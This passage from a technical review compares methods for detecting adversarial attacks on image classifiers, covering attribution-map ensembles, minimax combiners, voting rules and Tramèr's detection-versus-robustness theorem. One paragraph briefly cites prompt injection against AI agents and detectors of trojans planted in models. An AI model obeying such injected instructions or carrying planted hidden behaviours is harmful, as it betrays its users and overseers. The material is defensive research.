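Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An ordinary gradient passes back through any unit whose input f was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal to be positive:

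r_below = r_above if f > 0 and r_above > 0, otherwise 0

This removes evidence that passes through units that lower the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the label's score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_p = Σ_q R_q · (a_p · w_pq) / (Σ_h a_h · w_hq)

R_p is the relevance of unit p, a_p is its output, and w_pq is the weight connecting it to unit q in the next layer. If unit q has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. At the end, the pixels' relevances add up to the label's score.

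A network with two pixels shows how the maps can differ. Let pixel A be 0.8 and pixel B be 0.4, and let the score be 4·ReLU(A − B) − ReLU(A + B − 0.6), which comes to 1.0. With a black image as the blank one, the maps are:

| Map | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3.0 | −5.0 |
| Integrated gradient | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 2.8 | −1.8 |

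The vanilla gradient makes B the more influential pixel, because it measures the effect of a small further change. The integrated gradient and relevance propagation divide up the existing score, so A counts for more. These two methods agree in this tiny network but generally differ in deeper ones. Still, all four maps depend on the same classifier and weights, which limits how independent their errors can be.

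### From five networks to one verdict

For each map, Wang and colleagues train a convolutional network as a sub-detector, whose output contributes to a joint decision. A fifth sub-detector receives the raw pixels. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, all five use VGG11, a standard eleven-layer design that the target classifier also uses. Metzen and colleagues, by contrast, added one small network.

Training a separate set of sub-detectors for every known attack would be impractical, so Wang and colleagues group the attacks by norm. They make two attacked copies of each clean image, one with an L2 attack and one with an L∞ attack. Each sub-detector learns to label an image as clean, L2 or L∞, with no label for L0 attacks. Because the two families have separate labels, a sub-detector can learn one pattern for the faint changes that L∞ attacks tend to spread over the whole image and another for the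 more concentrated changes of L2 attacks.

Each of the five sub-detectors outputs three probabilities, giving fifteen numbers per image. A combiner turns these into one verdict. X-Ensemble uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, as its combiner. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data and applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the guided-backpropagation network's L∞ probability exceeds 0.7. The trees then vote on whether the image is "clean" or "attacked", and the forest outputs only that verdict, without distinguishing between norms.

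A random forest can learn that one sub-detector is reliable only when another agrees with it, which a fixed voting rule can't express. According to Wang and colleagues, the forest's main purpose is robustness rather than accuracy, since no single sub-detector was best against every attack. They also value that its output changes in jumps. A tiny change to the image usually leaves every tree's output the same, so the forest provides no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. The sub-detectors beneath it are ordinary networks and do provide gradients.

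Flagged images go to a repair stage, which adds random noise to some of the most influential pixels and passes the result to a retrained classifier. The paper doesn't report the forest's false-positive rate directly, but the system's accuracy on clean images allows a rough estimate of the minimum. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the complete system was 82% accurate, compared with 86% for the unprotected classifier. On ImageNet, the figures were 89% and 95%. In Wang and colleagues' description, only flagged images are repaired, so the lost accuracy must come from clean images that the detector flagged. The false-positive rate is therefore at least roughly 4% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The true rates could be much higher, because repaired images often still get the right label.

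### Detectors that see only the logits

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, designed the individual networks in almost the opposite way. Their four sub-detectors are simple, with three layers of 256 units, and receive only the target classifier's logits. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input is ten numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values. The sub-detectors receive no information about where in the image a change occurred, and if a clean and an attacked image produce the same logits, each sub-detector must give both images the same score.

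The sub-detectors are trained on different attacks. All the attacks use PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.125 on CIFAR-10, about 32 brightness steps, but each maximises a different loss. In the table below, p is the classifier's probabilities on the clean image and p′ is its probabilities on the altered one. The table gives the four losses and their values for an image that starts at p = (0.9, 0.1), where the first label is correct.

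| Loss that the attack maximises | Formula | If p′ = (0.2, 0.8) | If p′ = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p′(correct label) | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Σ p · ln(p/p′) | 1.15 | 0.37 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 2 · arccos(Σ √(p · p′)) | 1.57 | 0.93 |
| Gini impurity | 1 − √(Σ p′²) | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Only Gini impurity favours an even split of probability across classes, so a sub-detector trained on Gini attacks learns to recognise the logits of uncertain predictions and may miss those of confident ones. Granese and colleagues saw this with one L1 attack, where the Gini sub-detector's accuracy on attacked images dropped to 0%.

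### Deriving the minimax combiner

The defender has four such detectors, doesn't know which attack is coming, and has no further data to train a combiner. For a given image, let q_k be the probability of an attack according to sub-detector k. The combiner has to choose a single probability q. Granese and colleagues begin by asking for the q with the smallest worst-case cost:

min over q, max over k of [−q_k · ln q − (1 − q_k) · ln(1 − q)]

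The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy, the expected penalty for predicting q when the true probability is q_k. They call this problem intractable and replace it. Because there are only two possible outcomes, it can be solved by hand, but the solution isn't helpful. Whenever some outputs lie above 0.5 and others below, the best q is exactly 0.5, because its expected penalty is ln 2 whichever sub-detector is right, and any other q risks a larger penalty.

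The derivation continues by splitting the cost into two parts. One is the entropy of q_k, written H(q_k), which measures how uncertain sub-detector k is and doesn't depend on q. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

D(q_k ‖ q) = q_k · ln(q_k / q) + (1 − q_k) · ln((1 − q_k) / (1 − q))

This is the regret, the extra loss from announcing q when q_k was the right answer. Taking the maximum of each part separately gives an upper bound on the original loss. The entropy part of this bound is constant, so we only need to minimise the worst-case regret.

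The next step replaces the choice of a single worst sub-detector with a set of weights w_k that add up to 1. This doesn't change the maximum, because a weighted average of regrets can't exceed the largest one and can equal it by putting all the weight there. The average regret is convex in q and linear in the weights, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the minimum and maximum to change places:

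min over q, max over w of Σ w_k · D(q_k ‖ q) = max over w, min over q of Σ w_k · D(q_k ‖ q)

For fixed weights, the best q is the weighted mean of the outputs. Substituting it back turns the average regret into a mutual information:

I(w) = H(Σ w_k · q_k) − Σ w_k · H(q_k)

I(w) measures how much the verdict depends on which sub-detector supplies it. The combiner finds the weights that maximise I(w), uses them to average the sub-detectors' outputs, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. It recomputes the weights for every image.

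Suppose an attack fools three of the sub-detectors but not the one trained on Gini impurity. With invented outputs, the solution is:

| Sub-detector | Output q_k | Weight w_k | Regret at q = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini impurity | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The combined score is 0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.20, or about 0.56. A plain average would give 0.41, with a worst-case regret of 0.53. At a threshold of 0.5, the minimax combiner flags the image and the plain average doesn't.

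For any fixed q, the regret is largest at the highest or lowest output, so with a two-way verdict the exact solution always gives the outputs in between zero weight. The score would still be 0.56 if three sub-detectors output 0.90 and only one output 0.20. This helps when only one sub-detector recognises an attack, but a single bad error on a clean image can raise the score just as much, and adding more sub-detectors can't outvote that error. Raising the threshold above 0.56 would remove this false alarm, but the detector would then miss every attack that produces the same highest and lowest outputs.

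In practice the weights may not reach the optimum. Granese and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser that starts from equal weights, and they acknowledge that some images might need different settings. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) presents a later version that uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an iterative method designed for this kind of maximisation.

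The later version also states more clearly that the method is optimal only if every attack has at least one sub-detector that is effective against it. Even then, the method minimises regret relative to the sub-detectors' outputs, not the rate of wrong verdicts. A sub-detector that confidently calls an unfamiliar attack clean counts as much as the one that recognises it.

For an attack that no sub-detector has trained on, Granese and colleagues give an upper limit on the error:

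error on new attack ≤ error on known attacks + d + m

Here d is twice the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the probabilities that the known and new attacks produce an image in the set, and m measures how much the correct clean-or-attacked labels differ between the two settings. The limit is informative only when the attacks produce very similar images. PGD and a one-pixel attack almost never produce the same image, so d is close to its maximum of 2 and the upper limit on the error rate is larger than 1.

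### Voting rules and their false alarms

Simpler combiners need no optimisation or training. A system can flag an image if any sub-detector flags it, if a majority do, or only if all of them do. The table shows what these rules would do with five sub-detectors that each flag 5% of clean images, if their errors were independent.

| Rule | Clean images flagged | Attacks caught if each sub-detector catches 80% | Attacks caught if one catches 95% and the others 5% |
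|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 22.6% | 99.97% | 95.9% |
| At least three | 0.12% | 94.2% | 1.3% |
| All five | under 0.001% | 32.8% | under 0.001% |

A majority vote works very well when all the sub-detectors are fairly good at recognising the attack, but it almost never catches an attack that only one specialist recognises. Flagging an image when any sub-detector flags it keeps the specialist's detection rate, although each added sub-detector brings its own false alarms. To hold the total false-alarm rate at 5%, each of five sub-detectors could flag only about 1% of clean images, and the stricter thresholds would reduce detections.

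Real errors are not independent, because the same unusual photograph may confuse several networks. When errors on clean images overlap, the any-alarm rule raises fewer false alarms than the table shows, but a majority vote is less effective at removing them. Overlapping misses weaken every rule. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found a similar problem with spam filters for text messages. Requiring all or most of the filters to agree could make the ensemble less robust, because altered messages exploited weaknesses the filters shared.

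Results from other neighbouring fields give some idea of the size of the trade-off between detection and false positives. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors of prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in the web pages that an AI agent reads. Combining detectors caught more attacks but also flagged slightly more harmless inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* combines detectors that read different layers of a vision-language model. Against an attack absent from training, adding a third layer to one two-layer combination raised the detection rate from 79% to 90%, while precision fell from 98.7% to 97.8%. For a test set in which half the inputs are attacks, those figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 2%.

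Adding a different kind of detector tends to help more than adding another of the same kind. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes random forests that combine detectors of trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a trained model. Forests with detectors from several research teams had a lower cross-entropy loss than forests limited to one team's detectors. In one round, five detectors from three teams had a loss of 0.149, compared with 0.148 for the full set. X-Ensemble's sub-detectors are less varied, since they share an architecture and a set of training attacks, and four of them take maps derived from one classifier as input.

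A trained combiner can also use sub-detectors that aren't neural, such as the statistical scores in ENAD. The combiner's false-positive rate depends on its threshold and training data. Two-thirds of the images in the training set for X-Ensemble's sub-detectors are attacked. A forest fitted to the same mix would overestimate the probability of an attack where attacks are rare, so anyone deploying it there would need to require a much larger share of the trees' votes before raising an alarm.

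### Classifiers trained to disagree

An ensemble can also detect attacks without containing any detectors. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, train five classifiers together so that they agree on ordinary images and disagree on anything else. The training needs no attacked images. It minimises this cost:

J = average over n of [−ln p_n(correct label, given x)] + λ · average over pairs (n, m) of [p_n(x̃) · p_m(x̃)]

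Here p_n is the list of probabilities from classifier n, and x̃ is the image x with random noise added. The first part rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises agreement on noisy images, measured by multiplying the classifiers' probabilities for each label and adding the products. Two classifiers that both output (0.9, 0.1) have an agreement of 0.82, while outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.18. The factor λ sets the balance between the two parts.

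The combiner adds up each label's ranks across the classifiers. Each classifier gives rank 0 to its most likely label, rank 1 to the next, and so on. The ensemble's disagreement is the smallest total for any label. If three classifiers put "cat" first and two put it fourth, the total for "cat" is 6. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble flags images whose disagreement is above 5, so it would flag this image unless another label had a total of 5 or less.

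Bagnall and colleagues chose the threshold to limit false alarms, and the ensemble flagged only 0.9% of clean MNIST images and 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Adding mild random noise raised those rates to 30.4% and 39.2%, even though the ensemble still labelled 97.3% and 76.9% of the noisy images correctly. The training makes these false alarms likely, because it penalises the classifiers for agreeing on a noisy image even when they agree on the right label. A camera with a slightly noisy sensor could therefore trigger many false alarms.

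The ensemble also missed many attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.8% of FGSM images but only 48.8% of those from the basic iterative method and 42.6% of DeepFool images, although these attacks were designed only to cause a wrong label, not to create agreement. Adding agreement as a goal of the basic iterative method lowered detection to 27.1% but left more images correctly labelled. The ensemble flagged 6.4% of CW images made without taking it into account, hardly more than its false-positive rate on clean images, and half of the CW images it accepted received the wrong label.

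## Theory: what training on attacks gains and loses

If an attack is fixed in advance, statistics has an exact answer to the question of which detector is best. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published it in 1933. Among all tests with the same false-positive rate, the one that catches most attacks flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio:

r(x) = p_attack(x) / p_clean(x)

Here p_attack(x) and p_clean(x) are the densities of attacked and clean images at x, meaning how common images like x are in each group. Their ratio matters more than either density alone, as an invented example with four kinds of image shows.

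| Kind of image | Share of clean images | Share of attacked images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night scenes | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Grainy photographs | 3% | 20% | 6.7 |
| Photographs with a faint regular texture | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Everything else | 90% | 19% | 0.2 |

Suppose a detector may flag 5% of clean images. It catches the most attacks, 60%, by flagging the textured photographs. A detector based only on the clean column flags the rarest kinds of image first, so it reaches the 5% limit with night scenes and grainy photographs and catches 21% of attacks. A detector designed to measure only grain catches 20%, and it can't distinguish textured photographs from ordinary ones.

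### How a trained detector approximates the ratio

Nobody can write down the density of photographs, but a detector trained on both kinds of image doesn't need it. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) gives the output that minimises the squared error when a share π of the training images is attacked:

s(x) = π · p_attack(x) / [π · p_attack(x) + (1 − π) · p_clean(x)]

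This output rises whenever r(x) rises, so it ranks images in the same order as the likelihood ratio. The same holds for the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for neural networks. The share of attacked images in the training set changes the output but not the order. An image with a ratio of 4 gets an output of 0.80 if half the training images are attacked, 0.89 if two-thirds are, and 0.004 if one in 1,000 is.

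The ratio is also easier to learn than the densities. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that two densities determine their ratio but can't be recovered from it. A model of clean images has to learn how common dogs, ships and snow are. If an attack doesn't change these frequencies, they contribute the same factor to both densities and cancel in the ratio, so a trained detector can ignore them.

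A distribution-based detector flags images with a low clean density. This matches the likelihood ratio only if p_attack is the same everywhere, meaning that attacked images are spread evenly over all possible images. Real attacks make small changes to clean images, so attacked images are concentrated near clean ones.

Hand-crafted features limit what the detector can learn. The classifier in NSS, for example, can approximate the ratio only for the 18 numbers it receives. If an attack leaves its trace in something those numbers don't capture, more training data won't help the classifier detect it. The limit can still be useful when attacked images are scarce, because a classifier has much less to learn with 18 inputs than with 3,072.

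### An illustration in 100 dimensions

A simple model puts numbers on the trade-off. The figures below come from the model and are an illustration, not measurements of real detectors.

Let each clean "image" consist of 100 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attack adds 3 to the first number and leaves the others alone. The likelihood ratio is then

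r(x) = exp(3x₁ − 4.5)

so the best detector looks only at x₁ and flags large values. *CBD* (2023), which concerns the detection of hidden triggers planted in classifiers, uses the same special case of the lemma: for two normal distributions with the same spread and different means, the best test cuts the space in two with a flat boundary.

The trained detector's AUROC is the chance that x₁ is larger for a random attacked image than for a random clean one. The difference between the two values has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the chance that it is positive is Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12) = 0.983, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

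**The distance test.** A detector based only on the clean density flags images far from the clean mean, because here the density depends only on distance from that mean. The squared distance has a mean of 100 and a variance of 200 for a clean image, and a mean of 100 + 3² = 109 and a variance of 200 + 4 · 3² = 236 for an attacked one. The difference between the two squared distances has a mean of 9 and a variance of 436, or a standard deviation of 20.9. Sums of 100 terms are close to normal, so the AUROC is about Φ(9/20.9) = Φ(0.43) = 0.667. The test is weak because a clean image already lies about 10 units from the mean in a random direction, and a shift of 3 at right angles to that direction increases the distance only to about 10.4.

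Suppose a new attack adds 3 to the second number instead. The first number then has the same distribution in clean and attacked images, so the trained detector's AUROC drops to exactly 0.5. The distance test treats all directions alike, so its AUROC stays at 0.667.

**Two sub-detectors.** Suppose one sub-detector reads x₁, another reads x₂, and the combiner takes the larger value. The AUROC against an attack on x₁ then depends on four numbers: the attacked image's shifted x₁ and unshifted x₂, and the clean image's x₁ and x₂. Numerical integration gives a 4.4% chance that the shifted x₁ isn't the largest. In that case, each of the other three is equally likely to be the largest, and two of them belong to the clean image. The clean image therefore scores higher with probability 0.044 × 2/3 = 0.029, so the AUROC is 0.971. By symmetry, the result is the same for an attack on x₂.

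The table also includes a hand-crafted detector that sums the first ten numbers. An attack on any of those ten shifts the sum by 3, and the difference between two such sums has a standard deviation of √20, so the detector's AUROC for these attacks is Φ(3/√20) = 0.749.

| Detector | Attack on x₁ | Attack on x₂ | Attack on x₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on x₁ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Larger of two sub-detectors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
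| Sum of the first ten numbers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the clean mean | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the differences look larger. The detector trained on x₁ catches 91% of attacks on x₁, compared with 86% for the pair of sub-detectors and about 16% for the distance test. The distance test has better coverage, but few people would accept such a low detection rate.

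Taking the larger output is close to the best possible combination here. For an even mix of the two attacks, the likelihood ratio is the average of exp(3x₁ − 4.5) and exp(3x₂ − 4.5), and the larger term usually dominates because exponentials grow quickly. Adding the second specialist extends coverage to a second attack and lowers the AUROC on the first by about 0.01, which is the basic argument for an ensemble. The loss grows with more sub-detectors, and with 100 of them, one per number, the AUROC against an attack on any single number is about 0.80. This is still better than the distance test, but the defender would need to have trained on all 100 attacks.

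### How the illustration changes with its assumptions

A new attack can be at any angle θ to the old one. The trained detector's AUROC is then Φ(3 · cos θ / √2), which is 0.93 at 45 degrees and 0.86 at 60 degrees. The trained detector outperforms the distance test up to about 78 degrees. Related attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, probably correspond to small angles. In 100 dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.1 or −0.1, which would give the trained detector an AUROC of about 0.58 or 0.42.

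A detector trained on one attack can do worse than guessing on another. If the attack subtracts 3 from the first number instead of adding it, the detector trained on the addition has an AUROC of 0.017, because it ranks nearly every attacked image as safer than a clean one. The distance test's AUROC is again 0.667.

The distance test also gets worse with more dimensions. With 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, its score for the same shift of 3 falls to 0.53, because random variation in the other dimensions hides the shift. A detector given the direction of the shift still scores 0.983. This may be one reason why most distribution-based detectors measure hidden activations instead of pixels, and why two-sample tests gain so much from pooling a batch.

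But a real detector has to estimate the direction from data. Suppose its estimate is the difference between the average attacked image and the average clean one. In 100 dimensions, ten images of each kind give an AUROC of about 0.88 on the known attack, and 100 of each kind give about 0.97. The detector needs more images in higher dimensions.

The model leaves out several things that could change the comparison. Photographs don't follow a normal distribution, and their pixel values depend heavily on one another. Real attacks also change each image differently, so a neural detector must learn some pattern that the changes share, and a new attack could share part of that pattern. The model also has no classifier, although a real attacker can only use directions that change the classifier's label.

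In the illustration, the distributions of clean and attacked images overlap, so even the best detector makes mistakes. The usual derivation of the ratio, as in *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024), requires the density in the denominator to be above zero wherever the other density is. If attacks push images off the surface on which real images lie, as Metzen and colleagues suggested, the clean density there is zero and a perfect detector for that attack exists. High scores on known attacks are therefore less surprising than one might expect from the model.

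### Tramèr's theorem

All of this assumes that the attack is fixed. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for the attack it handles worst, which changes p_attack and removes the lemma's guarantee. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how hard this worst case is by relating it to the better-understood problem of building a classifier that labels attacked images correctly.

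Tramèr treats the classifier and the detector as one program that outputs either a label or a rejection. This program is robust on an image at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly;
- it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so it is robust on an image only if it labels every altered version correctly. The theorem is that one can use any detector that is robust at distance ε to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least as many images.

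The classifier works as follows on an input x̂, which may or may not be attacked:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

The proof is short. Let x be a clean image on which the detector is robust at ε, and let x̂ be an altered version within ε/2 of it. Every input that the search can reach lies within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector never accepts such an input with a wrong label, so any label the search finds is correct. The search always finds one, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. ∎

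A one-dimensional example illustrates the halving. A clean cat is at 0 on a line and a clean dog is at 10. The detector labels everything below 2 "cat" and everything above 8 "dog", and rejects the rest, so no change of up to 8 can make it accept the cat as a dog. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches everything within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8. The only accepted inputs it finds are below 2, all labelled "cat". If the attacker moved the cat to 5 and the search reached 5 in each direction, it would find both labels. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

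The theorem has a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector, which rejects an input if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of it differently. Suppose an attacker can move a clean image by at most ε. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker would have to reach an image where every point within ε/2 also gets that wrong label. This is impossible because the point halfway back to the clean image is within ε/2 of both images, and the classifier is always right within ε/2 of the clean one. The drawback is that the detector also rejects any clean image that lies close to a decision boundary.

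Neither direction depends on how the detector works, so the same limit applies to neural ensembles, hand-crafted features and models of clean data. The theorem also extends results about robust classifiers to detectors. Tramèr mentions one that matters for ensembles, a trade-off that earlier work found between robustness to different types of change, such as L1 and L∞.

### What published results would imply

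The theorem gives a way to check whether a detection result is plausible. Halve the distance, and ask whether anyone has a classifier that robust. Most detector papers don't report robustness in the required form, so Tramèr uses a cautious lower limit:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − missed attacks − classifier's ordinary error

For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of up to 20%, missed up to 19% of attacks with an L2 limit of 4, and protected a classifier with a 5% error rate. Together, the detector and classifier would have a robust accuracy of at least 56%. This implies that a slow classifier could reach the same robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 2, compared with 10% for the best classifier that Tramèr knew of.

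He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any then known. Several use the hand-crafted or distribution-based methods that Wang and colleagues chose as rivals, or close relatives of them:

| Detector | Dataset and limit on the attack | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
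| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20 brightness steps | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| TWS | ImageNet, L∞ of 26 brightness steps | at least 7% | 5% |

The published numbers have these implications only if they would hold against every attack within the limit. Most of the papers tested fixed attacks made without knowledge of the detector, and Tramèr treats those results as if they approximated the worst case. A detector can catch 98% of FGSM and CW images without contradicting the theorem. The comparison makes it implausible that such a detector would do as well against every attack of the same size, and researchers had already broken many of the detectors with stronger attacks.

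One MNIST detector was reported to perform well against detector-aware attacks with an L2 limit of 8.9. That claim was impossible from the start, because the limit is more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can therefore replace a 3 with a real 8.

Defences with mathematical proofs give a fairer comparison, because their claims can't rest on weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier, whose labels provably stay the same within the limit, reached 39% at 4 brightness steps and 33% at 8. A certified detector reached 37% at 8 steps and 32% at 16. The figures agree closely, but two pairs of numbers are limited evidence. Tramèr also considers the theorem less informative for certified defences, since unlimited computation clearly would help to certify a classifier.

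### Does a slow classifier matter?

One objection is that the classifier in the theorem is useless in practice. Its second step searches a region of thousands of dimensions for an input that a neural network accepts, and no known method can do this reliably. So a good detector needn't lead to a good practical classifier.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Robust classifiers seem to be limited by data. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on attacked images with their correct labels reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set but do much worse on new images, and more computing power wouldn't obviously fix that. The theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector, so if it were far more robust than any known classifier, it would be a breakthrough even if it took a year to label one image.

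This argument rests on current experience rather than proof, and it has exceptions. Tramèr cites artificial problems in which robust classification is possible but computationally infeasible, and the theorem doesn't establish that detection is hard for those. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task on which a defence that computes more after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model. Their task is generative and relies on cryptography, so it provides little evidence about image classification. They also cite a 2022 evaluation of defences that do extra work on each image, which found that all of them required more computation and none beat ordinary fixed defences against attacks adapted to them. For image classifiers, the evidence still favours Tramèr's view.

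The type of task also seems to matter. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, found that detecting bad inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification but not for generation. According to the later version, this is partly because two correct labels must agree, so a disagreement between two classifiers reveals an error, whereas two good answers to an open-ended request can differ.

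The converse construction is also slow, but there are faster approximations. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's margin, the gap between its highest score and the next one. If L limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes, a successful attack of size ε can't produce a margin above c · L · ε, where c is a constant, because the wrong label wasn't ahead before the attack and the attack can raise its lead only by that much. With c · L = 2 and ε = 0.5, rejecting every image with a margin of 1 or less catches every successful attack of size 0.5 or less, whatever method produced it.

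The difficulty is that many clean images also have small margins. For ordinary networks the provable values of L are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each input, and the guarantee then covers only some attacks. They tested a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with an L2 limit of 0.5, which is less than a third of the L2 length of the perturbation that an L∞ attack of 8 brightness steps produces. One of their detectors flagged 93.6% of clean images. When the classifier was first trained on attacked images, this fell to 32.2%, with at least 99% of attacks caught. This fits the theorem well, because the detector became usable, though still not very practical, only when the classifier became more robust.

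### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as the usual L1, L2 and L∞ distances do. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the size of the block containing the changed pixels, doesn't obey it, because two small patches in opposite corners combine into a change that only a very large block can contain.

The definition of robustness also favors detectors. As *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out, it lets a detector reject even an infinitesimal change without penalty. A program that accepted only the exact clean images would count as perfectly robust, although in use it would reject a photograph after the slightest compression. The ensemble of disagreeing classifiers by Bagnall and colleagues had a similar problem in practice, raising many false alarms under mild noise. A detector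 that must also accept harmless small changes has a harder task than the one in the theorem.

Finally, the theorem concerns a detector that its designers finish before the attack arrives. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, let the defender see all the unlabelled test images, some of them attacked, before training. Rejection does seem to help in this setting. For data on which a perfect classifier could withstand changes of size 2ε, their analysis covers attacks up to 3ε with rejection, compared with ε without it, provided the training procedure finds a suitable classifier, which it may not. A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8 brightness steps, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. The defender must collect the inputs and retrain before answering, so the method would suit a service that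 processes images overnight better than a camera in a car.

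## Experiments in which the detector has trained on the attack

If the attack is fixed in advance, a detector that trains on it should do well, and according to the theory it could score perfectly. Known-attack tests measure how close real detectors come to a perfect score. Wang and colleagues based their conclusion about neural networks on such a test.

The experiments used two VGG11 classifiers, one trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the other on CIFAR-10. X-Ensemble's detector was trained on eight attacks and then tested on each one separately. Three were L∞ attacks (FGSM and the untargeted and targeted versions of PGD), and five were L2 attacks (DeepFool and the untargeted and targeted versions of CW and DDN).

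The experiments included grey-box and black-box tests. The black-box tests used a substitute classifier of a different design, such as a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. The table shows the average of the published AUROC values within each family.

| Test | Family | X-Ensemble | PixelDefend | Mahalanobis | TWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, grey-box | L∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, grey-box | L2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
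| CIFAR-10, grey-box | L∞ | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, grey-box | L2 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box | L∞ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box | L2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | L∞ | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | L2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

X-Ensemble's lead over the best rival never exceeds about 0.05, and it trails PixelDefend slightly on black-box L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The best rival is PixelDefend in six rows, Mahalanobis in one and TWS in one, but each of these three does much worse than X-Ensemble on at least one attack family.

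### Where the general claim fails

Wang and colleagues concluded that neural detectors, including PixelDefend, generally outperform the other two kinds. The grey-box scores on CIFAR-10 don't support this for PixelDefend:

| Attack | X-Ensemble | PixelDefend | Mahalanobis | TWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| PGD, targeted | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
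| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| CW, untargeted | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CW, targeted | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| DDN, untargeted | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DDN, targeted | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

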